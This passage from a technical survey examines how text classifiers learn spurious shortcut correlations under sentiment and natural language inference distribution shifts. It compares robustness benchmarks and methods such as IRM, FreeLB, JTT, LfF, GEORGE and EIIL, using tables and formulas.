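Random variation between samples causes a similar problem. Kamath and colleagues started with three environments in which the core feature was wrong exactly 25% of the time, then changed these rates to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1% and made similarly small changes to the shortcut. The best solution that still met the strict form of IRMv1's condition ignored the input. λ therefore has to be large enough to discourage the shortcut but small enough to tolerate such variation, and they knew of no principled way to choose it. In the original coloured-digit experiments, Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings partly by accuracy on the reversed test set and ERM's arbitrarily. A developer who doesn't know how the shortcut will change can't tune on such a test set.

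## What happens on sentiment data and other natural changes of text?

IRM's largest gains came from tests in which researchers planted a shortcut and then reversed it. Classifiers more often face natural shifts, such as from product reviews to tweets, where nobody knows in advance which correlations will change. Researchers often study these shifts with sentiment classification because many different websites carry reviews. Models from plain training lose almost no accuracy when they are trained on one of the most popular review collections and tested on another. They lose far more on collections chosen for their difficulty, but even there the best alternative method in the main comparison gains only about a point on average. Gains of 30 to 40 points appear only when someone plants a shortcut word in the training data.

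*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of change, and a natural shift can contain both. In a *diversity shift*, the test data include kinds of input that the training data lacked, but the process that produces the data stays the same. In a *correlation shift*, spurious correlations from the training data change or reverse. Moving from film reviews to reviews of kitchen appliances causes a diversity shift because it brings in new vocabulary. A correlation shift occurs if "horror" stops being associated with bad reviews. Group DRO, product of experts and IRM target correlation shift, so they have little to improve when a test consists mostly of new vocabulary.

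### Review collections that hardly differ

In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) collected the most common pairs of training and test sets from 177 papers published from 2020 to 2022. They then fine-tuned 19 pretrained language models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters, meaning they trained them further on the labelled examples in the ordinary way. They judged that a pair was no longer a useful test of OOD robustness if a model scored above 90% on data like its training data and lost at most 3 points on the other test set. Fourteen pairs met these criteria.

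The table gives some of their results for classifying sentiment as positive or negative. SST contains single sentences from professional film reviews, and IMDb contains full-length reviews by ordinary viewers. Each row shows whichever of the 19 models held up best.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy on own test set | Accuracy on other test set | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Amazon | 92.4% | 94.9% | +2.5 |
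| IMDb | Yelp | 89.1% | 91.0% | +1.9 |
| SST | Yelp | 96.0% | 97.5% | +1.5 |
| SST | Amazon | 96.0% | 95.7% | −0.3 |
| IMDb | SST | 91.4% | 91.1% | −0.3 |
| SST | IMDb | 96.0% | 95.3% | −0.7 |
| Yelp | IMDb | 98.6% | 94.8% | −3.8 |
| Yelp | SST | 97.0% | 93.0% | −4.0 |
| IMDb | Tweets | 89.1% | 81.3% | −7.8 |

SST and IMDb texts differ in length and in who wrote them, but both are about films, and the best models lose less than a point when trained on either one and tested on the other. Another common pair, SST and Rotten Tomatoes, involves no change of source, because the SST sentences come from Rotten Tomatoes. Performance barely drops even when the subject changes from films to products or restaurants.

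Only the move to tweets clearly hurts performance. In three rows the model does better on the unfamiliar reviews, probably because Amazon and Yelp reviews are easier to classify. The same difference in difficulty may explain the drops for models trained on Yelp. The one whose accuracy fell by 3.8 points still classified 94.8% of the IMDb reviews correctly, more than any IMDb-trained model in the table.

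The typical model does worse than these figures, since each row shows the best of 19. But if a well-chosen model from plain training loses less than a point, a method for avoiding shortcuts has very little to recover. This affects some standard benchmarks. For sentiment, GLUE-X (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trains models on SST and tests them on IMDb, Yelp and Amazon, and the best models lose at most 0.7 points on each of these pairs.

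Challenge sets for sentiment have become easy too. On the counterfactual film reviews that Kaushik and colleagues collected, the best fine-tuned model got 94.5% right, 2.1 points below its ordinary accuracy. In natural language inference, by contrast, the best scores on two of the three kinds of HANS sentence were only 70% and 71%. Sentiment tests therefore leave less room than inference tests for any method to beat ERM.

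### How BOSS picks harder shifts

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, also concluded that most earlier tests were too easy. They built BOSS, a benchmark of five tasks, each with one training set and three OOD test sets. The benchmark's code repository, *ood nlp*, lists three principles: the training set should teach a model enough to do the task, the datasets should come from clearly different distributions, and the shifts should be challenging.

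For natural language inference, Yuan and colleagues chose MNLI as the training set because it is large and covers more kinds of text than SNLI. They used SimCSE, which turns sentences into vectors, to measure how similar each candidate test set was to MNLI. Then they trained a model on MNLI in the ordinary way and tested it on every candidate. The model scored 89.4% on MNLI.

| Candidate | Similarity to MNLI (out of 100) | Accuracy after training on MNLI | Chosen |
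|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 47 | 87.3% | No |
| BioNLI (biomedical abstracts) | 2 | 77.6% | No |
| DocNLI (news and Wikipedia) | 35 | 75.7% | No |
| CB (news, fiction and conversation) | 68 | 63.4% | No |
| WANLI (machine-written pairs based on MNLI) | 85 | 63.3% | Yes |
| ContractNLI (legal contracts) | 4 | 37.1% | Yes |
| ANLI (pairs that people wrote to fool models) | 16 | 36.2% | Yes |

The drop on SNLI is only 2 points. ESIM, the older network that Williams and colleagues tested, lost more than 11 points on the same shift, so better models have eliminated most of the drop without any special method.

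A difference in subject matter doesn't explain which shifts are hard. BioNLI is even less similar to MNLI than ContractNLI is, yet accuracy falls by only 12 points, though BioNLI is easier because it has two labels instead of three. Accuracy falls by 26 points on WANLI, the most similar candidate. Yuan and colleagues would normally have excluded a set this similar, but they kept WANLI because it was built from MNLI.

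For sentiment, the training set is 30,000 Amazon reviews with one, three or five stars, which count as negative, neutral and positive. The test sets are SST, tweets from the SemEval competition, and DynaSent, which contains sentences that were difficult for earlier classifiers. Plain training gets 90.9% on Amazon, 75.2% on SST, 49.9% on SemEval and 47.4% on DynaSent.

These drops are larger than those in the previous table, where a model trained on film reviews lost 8 points on tweets. The neutral label may account for much of the difference. A three-star review usually mixes praise and complaint, while a neutral tweet may express no opinion. Suppose a model classified 81% of the positive and negative tweets correctly but missed every neutral one. With equal numbers of each label, as in BOSS, it would score 54%, close to the actual result. Avoiding shortcuts would not fix a drop caused by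 a change in what the label means.

Faulty or ambiguous labels are a less likely explanation for the low score on DynaSent. *DynaSent* (2020) estimates that humans reach an F1 of 88 on the first of its two parts, and almost half of the 1,280 crowd workers never disagreed with the final label.

Yuan and colleagues picked test sets for BOSS on which plain training did badly, so BOSS can't show how often plain training fails after an ordinary change of source. If anything, this choice favours the alternative methods, because Yuan and colleagues didn't look for test sets on which those methods did badly.

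### Five methods against plain training

Yuan and colleagues compared plain training with five other methods:

- EDA adds copies of the training texts with random changes, such as deleted or swapped words.
- FreeLB makes small changes to the vectors that represent the words, in the direction that most increases the loss, and trains the model to withstand them.
- Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies with confidence.
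- Label smoothing trains towards slightly less than 100% certainty.
- The ensemble follows Clark and colleagues in training the main model alongside a weak one.

Only the ensemble is meant to stop a model from using shortcuts. Focal loss resembles the debiased focal loss of Mahabadi and colleagues, but it relies on the main model's confidence, so it gives less weight to every easy example, whether or not a shortcut made it easy. The other three are general methods for making a model more robust. The table gives the preprint's accuracies for sentiment and inference, with the training distribution first in each group.

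| Method | Amazon | DynaSent | SemEval | SST | MNLI | ANLI | ContractNLI | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 90.9% | 47.4% | 49.9% | 75.2% | 89.4% | 36.2% | 37.1% | 63.3% |
| EDA | 91.7% | 46.4% | 48.0% | 75.8% | 65.6% | 34.5% | 46.3% | 46.4% |
| FreeLB | 91.4% | 47.9% | 47.9% | 76.7% | 89.8% | 36.1% | 40.9% | 63.6% |
| Focal loss | 91.0% | 46.2% | 50.1% | 76.8% | 89.2% | 36.5% | 39.3% | 63.3% |
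| Label smoothing | 90.2% | 47.3% | 46.4% | 76.2% | 89.7% | 36.5% | 39.4% | 62.9% |
| Ensemble | 50.7% | 41.8% | 55.0% | 63.4% | 77.7% | 35.2% | 17.8% | 17.8% |

Plain training averages 57.5% across the three sentiment shifts. Focal loss has the best average, 57.7%, and FreeLB ties with plain training. The four methods other than the ensemble all improve on SST, by 0.7 to 1.6 points, but three of them lose 2 to 4 points on tweets.

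On natural language inference, FreeLB gains 1.4 points on average, nearly all of it from ContractNLI. Scores on ContractNLI are hard to interpret because two models without any training on the task both scored 46.29%, probably by giving the same answer to every pair. Plain training scores lower than that, and EDA's apparent gain of 9 points brings it to 46.25%. Since EDA also lost 24 points on MNLI, it probably just moved closer to giving every pair the same answer.

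FreeLB beats plain training on nine of the 15 OOD test sets in BOSS, which also cover toxic comments, names in text and question answering. Its average gain across all 15 is 0.9 points, but this small lead is uncertain. FreeLB's biggest gain is 6.1 points on AdvCivil, a set of forum comments with added typos and distracting sentences. The preprint lists plain training's AdvCivil score as 57.5% in one table and 50.7% in another that should repeat it, a difference larger than the gain itself.

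Other entries also look like copying errors. EDA's four scores on toxic comments match those of plain training to two decimal places. The ensemble scores 17.79% on both ContractNLI and WANLI. WANLI has 5,000 test pairs, so a single model's accuracy there must be a multiple of 0.02 points, and 17.79 isn't one. The WANLI score therefore almost certainly comes from a different test set, though the ContractNLI score may be right.

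The ensemble's only improvement in the benchmark is a 5-point gain on tweets, and its other results are too poor to be a fair test of shortcut avoidance. It lost 40 points on Amazon reviews, while the same approach lost about one point on MNLI in Clark and colleagues' experiments. A likely reason is that single words reveal most of a review's sentiment, so a weak model can learn much of the real task and the main model has little left to learn from the remaining examples.

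Yuan and colleagues conclude in the abstract of the NeurIPS version that the five methods do not significantly improve on plain fine-tuning. That is a fair summary for robustness methods in general, but it provides little evidence about methods such as Group DRO or confidence regularisation, which they did not test.

A larger model helped more than any of the five methods. After plain training, T5-3B (about 3 billion parameters, several times more than the model in the table) averaged 51.9% on the inference shifts, compared with 45.5% for the smaller model. On sentiment the improvement was only 1.2 points, which again suggests that the labels are part of the problem there.

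The evidence for shortcut avoidance is better when the change is a small edit to familiar text. Gokhale and colleagues altered the SNLI test pairs with six automatic procedures, such as swapping characters or replacing words with near-synonyms. Learned-mixin made the model more robust to all six than plain training did, and had the best average. Filtering out the easy training examples had given the best scores on HANS, but it made the model less robust to all six procedures. Neither result shows what happens when the whole source of the text changes, but the failure of filtering is further evidence that its success on HANS was narrow.

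### Does ordinary accuracy predict accuracy elsewhere?

Yuan and colleagues also used plain training to produce many models of varying quality by changing the model size, the amount of data, the length of training and the number of trainable parameters. They plotted OOD accuracy against in-distribution accuracy and found three main patterns.

Most often, accuracy on other distributions rises linearly with accuracy on the training distribution. Sentiment data mostly follows this pattern, but once accuracy on Amazon reaches about 85%, each extra point there comes with a larger gain on the other datasets.

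For question answering, the line bends more sharply, with OOD accuracy growing slowly at first and then much faster. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn a dataset's shortcuts early in training and the actual task later, so early progress doesn't transfer.

In natural language inference, OOD accuracy first falls and then rises as accuracy on MNLI improves. The proposed explanation is that word overlap acts as a distracting second task, which a middling model learns better than a weak one and a strong model learns not to rely on. This fits the results on HANS, where RoBERTa-large did much better than BERT without any special method. But Yuan and colleagues did not measure how much each model relied on overlap, and the models' scores on ANLI all lie between about 28% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

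On AdvCivil, models that do better on ordinary forum comments do worse on the altered ones, a result that doesn't fit any of the three patterns. Yuan and colleagues think the better models rely more on spurious correlations, which the alterations destroy.

If OOD accuracy on sentiment data rises along a line with accuracy on Amazon reviews, a developer can improve it by collecting more Amazon reviews or using a better pretrained model. A new method adds something only if its OOD accuracy is higher than that of a plain-training model with the same accuracy on Amazon. FreeLB gained 1.5 points on SST and 0.5 on Amazon, so if the line is steep enough, much of the SST gain could come from the higher Amazon accuracy. On inference, a higher MNLI score is a less reliable sign of progress, at least for weaker models.

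### Shortcut words in sentiment data

The methods in BOSS don't look for particular shortcuts. In sentiment data, many shortcuts are single words, which makes them easier to find. In SST, for example, 92% of the training sentences that contain "Spielberg" are positive, though the name itself expresses no opinion.

Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, studied what happens inside a model when it learns a spurious correlation between a word and a label. They took 50,000 Amazon reviews and deleted some so that every remaining review with the word "book" was positive and every one with "movie" was negative. Then they fine-tuned RoBERTa on the rest.

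A language model represents each word as a vector, and words with similar meanings usually have similar vectors. After fine-tuning, the model represented the nouns "movie" and "book" like words that express opinions. The nearest neighbours of "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture" before fine-tuning, and "flawed", "disappointing" and "baffled" afterwards. The neighbours of "book" changed from words like "store" and "library" to words like "perfect" and "remarkable".

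Chew and colleagues turned this into a score. Let *N<sub>i</sub>* be the *i*-th nearest neighbour of a word *w* before fine-tuning, *N′<sub>i</sub>* the *i*-th nearest afterwards, and *f*(*N*) the probability that a reference classifier gives to "positive" when it sees only the word *N*. With *K* = 100 neighbours,

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left| f(N_i) - f(N'_i) \right|$$

"Movie" scored 67.4 percentage points after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on the unfiltered ones. "Film", which the filtering did not affect, scored 0.03 in both cases.

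Their remedy is to keep the model close to its pretrained state, since pretraining uses no sentiment labels and can't have taught it that "movie" is negative. They call this family of methods NFL, for "doN't Forget your Language". One version freezes the language model and trains only the final classification layer. Another penalises changes in the vectors. A third adds the penalty

$$\lambda \sum_{i} (\theta_i - \theta_i^{0})^2$$

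to the ordinary loss, where *θ<sub>i</sub><sup>0</sup>* is the pretrained value of parameter *i* and λ is the strength of the penalty. The fourth, prompt tuning, freezes the language model but adds some trainable vectors to its input.

The table compares the methods on data filtered like the training data and on unfiltered examples that contain a shortcut word. In the second task, which uses forum comments, every training comment with the word "people" is toxic. The methods in the last two rows use extra data without the shortcut. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains a model on the filtered data, then retrains its final layer on unfiltered data.

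| Method | Amazon, filtered | Amazon, shortcut word uninformative | Comments, filtered | Comments, shortcut word uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 95.7% | 53.3% | 86.5% | 50.3% |
| NFL, frozen model | 89.5% | 77.3% | 75.3% | 70.3% |
| NFL, penalty on vectors | 92.9% | 85.7% | 78.9% | 73.4% |
| NFL, penalty on parameters | 95.3% | 91.3% | 84.8% | 80.9% |
| NFL, prompt tuning | 94.2% | 92.9% | 82.5% | 78.2% |
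| DFR with all the unfiltered data | 93.4% | 88.9% | 85.9% | 78.0% |
| Plain training on unfiltered data | 94.8% | 95.6% | 85.2% | 82.2% |

Plain training does little better than guessing once the word stops being informative. The penalty on parameters then raises accuracy by 38 points on the Amazon reviews and 31 on the comments, but lowers it by 0.4 and 1.7 points on data like the training data. On a mix of the two kinds of data, the penalty raises overall accuracy once the uninformative examples make up about 1% of the reviews or 5% of the comments. It also beats DFR on the uninformative examples, without using any unfiltered data.

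The result for the frozen model seems to conflict with the experiments of Grunenwald and colleagues, in which ERM with a frozen encoder relied heavily on inserted words, but the shortcuts differ. The inserted words appeared throughout a review, so they clearly affect even a frozen model's representation of it. "Movie" may appear only once, and a frozen model represents it much like "film", so the final layer can't easily distinguish the two.

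Chew and colleagues used shortcuts that no training example contradicted, which makes plain training look as bad as possible. In a further test where the shortcut words matched the label 80% or 90% of the time, the vectors still moved towards opinion words, but less. With the rarer planted names in ActorCorr, plain training lost far less accuracy on the conflicting reviews.

The strength of the NFL penalty also affects the results. Chew and colleagues tried seven values, from 1 to 20,000, and found that greater robustness generally came with lower accuracy on data like the training data. A developer who has only data with the shortcut can measure this drop in accuracy but can't tell how much robustness has improved.

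Natural shortcut words are harder to find than planted ones. Scoring the words requires a reference classifier. Chew and colleagues had no unfiltered data, so they had to use the model that might itself have learned the shortcuts. Human annotators agreed that 6 of the 10 highest-scoring words in SST were spurious, as were 53% of the top 50. For Amazon reviews, the figures were 5 of 10 and 40%.

As Chew and colleagues describe it, an earlier method by Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) instead needs several datasets for the same task. It looks for words that strongly affect a model's predictions and compares them across the datasets. A word that matters in film reviews but not in other reviews is probably a shortcut. In SST, 4 of the method's top 10 words and 32% of its top 50 were spurious.

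With either method, around half or more of the flagged words are false alarms, so masking them all would also remove useful words. Even the words that annotators confirmed are doubtful. The SST list includes "not", and the Amazon list includes "average" and "flashy". A classifier needs "not" to tell "not good" from "good", for the same reason that an inference model needs it. Penalising changes to the model is safer in this respect because it leaves every word in the text. But the accuracy gains in the table come from planted shortcuts within a single source, so they don't show that the penalty would help a model trained on Amazon reviews to classify tweets.

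## How do methods find groups that nobody has labelled?

Searching for shortcut words, as in the sentiment experiments, produces many false alarms, and group inference usually skips this step. A program infers which training examples belong together, often from the mistakes of a preliminary model, and the developer then trains as if the inferred groups were labelled. Three well-known methods close between a quarter and a half of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and Group DRO on MNLI, and between 11% and 95% of it on CivilComments.

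| Approach | Signal | Assumption | Training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Certain words in the text | The developer knows the shortcut | Group DRO or balancing |
| Just Train Twice (JTT) | Errors of a briefly trained model | That model has learned the shortcut but not yet the task | ERM with the errors repeated |
| Learning from Failure (LfF) | Examples that a deliberately biased model finds hard | The shortcut is easier to learn than the task | Weighted ERM, alongside the biased model |
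| GEORGE | Clusters in an ERM model's representations | The groups lie apart in those representations | Group DRO on the clusters |
| Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL) | The split on which a reference model is least invariant | The reference model relies on the shortcut | IRM or Group DRO |

### Rules

The negation groups in MNLI come from a rule, and researchers still use them, for example in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026). A rule is easy to apply and inspect, but someone has to think of it first.

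In *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a language model writes the rules. It reads training examples without their labels and proposes patterns, each as a line of code that is true or false for any text. The researchers keep a pattern only if its link with a label is statistically significant in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits the pattern out of some texts without changing their meaning. If this makes the classifier less confident in the associated label, the classifier was relying on the pattern.

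On MNLI, BERT relied on 9 of 10 candidate patterns and RoBERTa on 6. Using the rules to balance the data and retraining the final layer raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 points. On CivilComments, the same procedure reached 70.1% in the worst group, matching the published result that used hand-labelled groups. For sentiment, Ravuru and Srivastava found no pattern that the classifiers relied on, which is consistent with how little accuracy dropped between review collections.

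### Just Train Twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use a model's errors instead of a rule:

1. Train a model by ERM for *T* steps and stop early.
2. Collect the error set *E*, which contains every training example that this model misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set with *λ<sub>up</sub>* copies of each example in *E* and one copy of every other example.
4. Train a new model on this set by ERM.

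The second model therefore minimises

$$\lambda_{\text{up}} \sum_{(x,y)\in E} \ell(\theta; (x,y)) \; + \sum_{(x,y)\notin E} \ell(\theta; (x,y))$$

The early stop matters because a large network eventually fits all its training data and leaves no errors to collect. Liu and colleagues chose *T* and *λ<sub>up</sub>* by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so JTT still needs some group labels.

The next table shows which MNLI examples JTT repeats. The last two columns are estimates based on the group sizes and the error rates that Liu and colleagues report.

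| Group | Share of training data | Share misclassified by the first model | Share of the error set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, no negation | 27.9% | 41% | 38% |
| Neutral, no negation | 32.3% | 33% | 35% |
| Entailment, no negation | 32.7% | 22% | 24% |
| Neutral, negation | 1.0% | 67% | 2% |
| Contradiction, negation | 5.4% | 6% | 1% |
| Entailment, negation | 0.7% | 35% | 1% |

The first model misclassifies about 30% of the training data. Neutral pairs with a negation word, the group on which ERM does worst, have the highest error rate but make up only 2% of the misclassified examples. About 96% of the examples that JTT repeats contain no negation word.

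JTT still weakens the shortcut, because the first model rarely misclassifies contradictions that contain a negation word. In the original data, 76% of hypotheses with a negation word are contradictions. Counting each error five times would lower that share to about 56%.

The mix of groups in the error set seems to matter more than the individual examples. On the Waterbirds pictures, replacing every error with a random picture from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points. Keeping the set fixed for longer also helps. Worst-group accuracy was 88.6% when Liu and colleagues recomputed the set every 50 passes through the data, but 77.1% when they recomputed it every 10. CVaR DRO, an older method, reselects the examples with the highest loss at every step. On MNLI, its worst-group accuracy was 68.0%, compared with 67.9% for ERM.

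### Learning from Failure

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) first tested when a shortcut does harm, using images of digits whose colour matched the digit 99% of the time. A network trained to name the digit got 50.3% right on balanced test data, compared with 96.4% after training on data without the correlation. A network trained to name the colour lost almost no accuracy. The correlation was the same in both cases, but colour is easier to learn than shape.

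They also saw a difference in timing. When the shortcut was the easier feature, the loss on examples that fit it quickly fell to almost zero, while the loss on conflicting examples rose at first. LfF exploits this by training two networks at once. The biased network minimises the generalised cross-entropy loss

$$\frac{1 - p^{\,q}}{q}$$

where *p* is its probability for the correct label and *q* is a setting between 0 and 1. The gradient is *p<sup>q</sup>* times that of the ordinary loss. With *q* = 0.7, an example with *p* = 0.9 keeps 93% of its usual gradient and one with *p* = 0.1 keeps 20%. The biased network thus concentrates on whatever it found easy early in training.

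The main network gives each example the weight

$$W = \frac{\ell_B}{\ell_B + \ell_D}$$

where *ℓ<sub>B</sub>* is the biased network's loss on the example and *ℓ<sub>D</sub>* the main network's. Suppose the main network gives the correct label a probability of 0.5. If the biased network gives it 0.05, the weight is 0.81, and if the biased network gives it 0.95, the weight is 0.07. The biased network does the job of a bias-only model, but nobody has to tell it which shortcut to use.

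LfF raised accuracy on balanced data from 35.3% to 63.4% when 99.5% of the training digits fitted the shortcut. Nam and colleagues tested only images, so the text results below come from Liu and colleagues.

### Clustering with GEORGE

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) finds groups by clustering a model's internal representations. Its method, GEORGE, trains a network by ERM and takes the values in its second-to-last layer for every example. It compresses these values to a few dimensions and clusters the examples of each class separately, choosing the number of clusters automatically. Group DRO then treats each cluster as a group.

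The argument for clustering is that a classifier must be equally accurate on two groups of the same class if their representations have the same distribution. So if it is much less accurate on one group than on the other, their representations must differ to some degree. A clustering algorithm may still fail to separate the groups.

On CelebA, where blond men are the rare group, GEORGE raised worst-group accuracy from 40.3% to 53.7%, far below the 89.3% that Group DRO reached with the true labels. The cluster that best matched blond men contained most of them, but only about 14% of its members were blond men. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered representations from a separate, pretrained image model, that share rose to 93% and worst-group accuracy rose to 87.3%. But the pretrained representations did worse than GEORGE's own on the other datasets. GEORGE selects models by their accuracy on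 the worst cluster, so unlike JTT, it uses no group labels for validation. The original experiments include no text datasets.

### Splitting the data against a reference model

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, start from IRM, which needs environments where the shortcut's strength differs. EIIL creates them as follows:

1. Train a reference model by ERM and freeze it.
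2. Give each training example *i* a random probability *q<sub>i</sub>*(1) of belonging to environment 1, and *q<sub>i</sub>*(2) = 1 − *q<sub>i</sub>*(1) of belonging to environment 2.
3. Measure how strongly rescaling the reference model's logits would change the loss in each environment.
4. Adjust the probabilities to make this effect larger, and repeat steps 3 and 4.
5. Draw an environment for each example from its final probabilities.
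6. Train a new model on the two environments with IRM or Group DRO.

Steps 3 and 4 solve

$$\max_{q} \; \sum_{e=1}^{2} \Big\| \nabla_{w|w=1} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i(e)\, \ell\big(w \cdot \tilde\Phi(x_i),\, y_i\big) \Big\|$$

where Φ̃ is the reference model and *N* the number of examples. This is essentially the IRMv1 penalty used in reverse. IRM keeps the environments fixed and changes the model to reduce the penalty, while EIIL keeps the model fixed and changes the environments to increase it.

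A reference model might classify the 1,000 film reviews using only the word "horror", with 90% confidence in each prediction. If a random split leaves the model right 90% of the time in both halves, rescaling its logits does not reduce its loss in either, so the penalty is zero. If the split instead puts the 900 reviews that fit the shortcut in one environment and the 100 conflicting ones in the other, the model is underconfident in the first and wrong every time in the second, so the penalty is as large as it can be.

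With two labels and the logistic loss, EIIL's penalty is always largest when one environment contains all of the reference model's errors and the other contains all of its correct predictions. This is because scaling up the logits raises the loss on every example the model gets wrong and lowers it on every example it gets right. EIIL's ideal split is therefore the same one JTT would make with the same first model.

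On Colored MNIST with the colours reversed, EIIL followed by IRM reached 68.4% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for IRM using the environments supplied in the dataset and 13.8% for ERM. On Waterbirds, EIIL followed by Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, and it worked better when the reference model was not fully trained.

CivilComments has 269,038 training comments, too many for the gradual search to be practical. Creager and colleagues instead sorted the comments into bins by the reference model's prediction and separated the two labels within each bin. They report that this amounted to separating errors from correct predictions. Paranjape, Dasigi and colleagues (*AGRO*, 2022) concluded from the experimental details that EIIL had used the labels as groups. Either split violates the invariance condition as much as possible, because the condition doesn't specify which label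 goes to which environment in each bin. But if the groups are the labels, Group DRO would only protect the worse-performing label, without finding any shortcut.

### How much of the gap they close

EIIL's MNLI result comes from *Modeling the Q-Diversity in a Min-max Play Game for Robust Optimization* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2023). Each row of the table compares a method's worst-group accuracy with the ERM and Group DRO scores from the same study. All the methods had group labels for validation.

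| Dataset | Method | Study | ERM | Method's score | Group DRO | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | LfF | Liu and colleagues | 67.9% | 70.2% | 77.7% | 23% |
| MNLI | EIIL | Wu, Zheng and colleagues | 67.9% | 70.9% | 76.6% | 34% |
| MNLI | JTT | Liu and colleagues | 67.9% | 72.6% | 77.7% | 48% |
| CivilComments | LfF | Liu and colleagues | 57.4% | 58.8% | 69.9% | 11% |
| CivilComments | EIIL | Creager and colleagues | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% | 66% |
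| CivilComments | JTT | Liu and colleagues | 57.4% | 69.3% | 69.9% | 95% |

JTT does best on both datasets, but its success on CivilComments is weak evidence that it found the right groups. Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels does about as well as Group DRO on that dataset. Only 11% of the training comments are toxic, so a first model probably misses many of them, and repeating the comments it misclassified would also help to balance the labels.

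JTT's scores also vary between studies. On MNLI, *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence* (2024) reports 70.2% for JTT and *Outlier-Aware Training for Improving Group Accuracy Disparities* (2022) reports 75.5%. This 5.3-point difference is larger than JTT's original gain of 4.7 points over ERM.

On MNLI, JTT lowers average accuracy by 3.8 points, compared with 1.0 for Group DRO. If ERM's worst group becomes more common and the rest of the test data stays the same, JTT is sure to overtake ERM only once that group makes up 45% of the data, and Group DRO only once it makes up 9%. On CivilComments, the thresholds are 11% for JTT and 23% for Group DRO.

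### What the mistakes have to mean

Apart from the rules, these methods assume that an early or weak model's mistakes mark the examples where the shortcut fails. GEORGE relies on this assumption less directly, because it needs the model's representations to separate the groups that the model handles badly. Newer methods make the same assumption. Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, retrain a model's last layer on equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss examples. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) treats the images that a biased model gets wrong as the group where the shortcut fails, then applies Group DRO.

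Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, state the assumption as a formula for two labels. Let ρ be the share of training examples that fit the shortcut, and suppose the first model follows the shortcut on all but a small share ε of examples. Then the share of its errors that conflict with the shortcut is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}$$

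For Waterbirds, with ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, this gives 72%. The actual share in JTT's error set was only about 46%. Nearly all the other errors were waterbirds on water, where the shortcut gives the right answer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model misclassified these because waterbirds are the rarer label. Removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, so JTT benefits from errors that have nothing to do with the background.

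The assumption fits MNLI even less well. Only 1.7% of the training examples are entailment or neutral pairs that contain a negation word, while the first model misclassifies about 30% of all training examples. Even if it got every one of those pairs wrong, they would make up less than 6% of its errors.

Creager and colleagues tested the assumption by varying the share of flipped labels in Colored MNIST. When more than 20% were flipped, ERM learned colour, and EIIL matched or beat IRM that used the supplied environments. When less than 10% were flipped, ERM learned the digits' shapes and did well, but EIIL failed because the reference model's mistakes no longer had much to do with colour. When they replaced the reference model with one that looked only at colour, EIIL did well at every noise level.

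## Why can guessed groups fit the training data and fail elsewhere?

Group inference can raise worst-group accuracy on data from the same source as the training set, but Paranjape and colleagues found that two of these methods scored below ERM on average on natural language inference and sentiment data from other sources. The preliminary model may make too few errors to form useful groups, or many of its apparent errors may come from wrong labels. The guessed groups may also leave a second shortcut in place or differ in their mix of labels. Newer methods address some of these problems, but their gains on other datasets are mostly small.

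### Too few errors, or the wrong ones

JTT trains a preliminary model, then retrains with extra copies of the examples that model got wrong. The preliminary model must make enough mistakes for this to work, so JTT stops training it early. Ravuru and Srivastava left JTT out of their CivilComments experiments because BERT's error rate after ordinary training was only about 3%, which was too low.

A better pretrained model also makes different errors. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT and RoBERTa on MNLI with and without JTT and averaged the results over three runs.

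| Test | BERT, ERM | BERT, JTT | RoBERTa, ERM | RoBERTa, JTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS, all pairs | 52.4% | 58.2% | 74.5% | 72.5% |
| HANS, non-entailments with word overlap | 9.5% | 34.2% | 80.5% | 74.3% |
| SNLI | 80.1% | 75.4% | 84.3% | 81.9% |

BERT gets nearly all the misleading overlap pairs wrong, so its training errors probably include many examples of that kind. RoBERTa already gets 80.5% of them right, so its errors are more likely to come from other difficulties, and repeating them in training lowered its HANS score. JTT also reduced accuracy on SNLI for both networks. BERT's HANS score rose overall, but the scores imply that its accuracy on entailments, which make up half of the HANS pairs, fell from 99% to about 85%.

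### Mislabelled examples

A model that has learned the task should predict the true class of a mislabelled example, so mislabelled examples tend to be counted among its errors. Suppose a training set has 10,000 examples, 200 of them mislabelled, and the preliminary model's predictions differ from the labels on 450 examples, including all 200 mislabelled ones. If each of the 450 is then counted 20 times, the total weight is 9,550 + 450 × 20 = 18,550. The mislabelled examples make up 4,000 of that, so their share rises from 2% to about 22%. The other 250 errors, which the developer hoped to emphasise, make up 27%.

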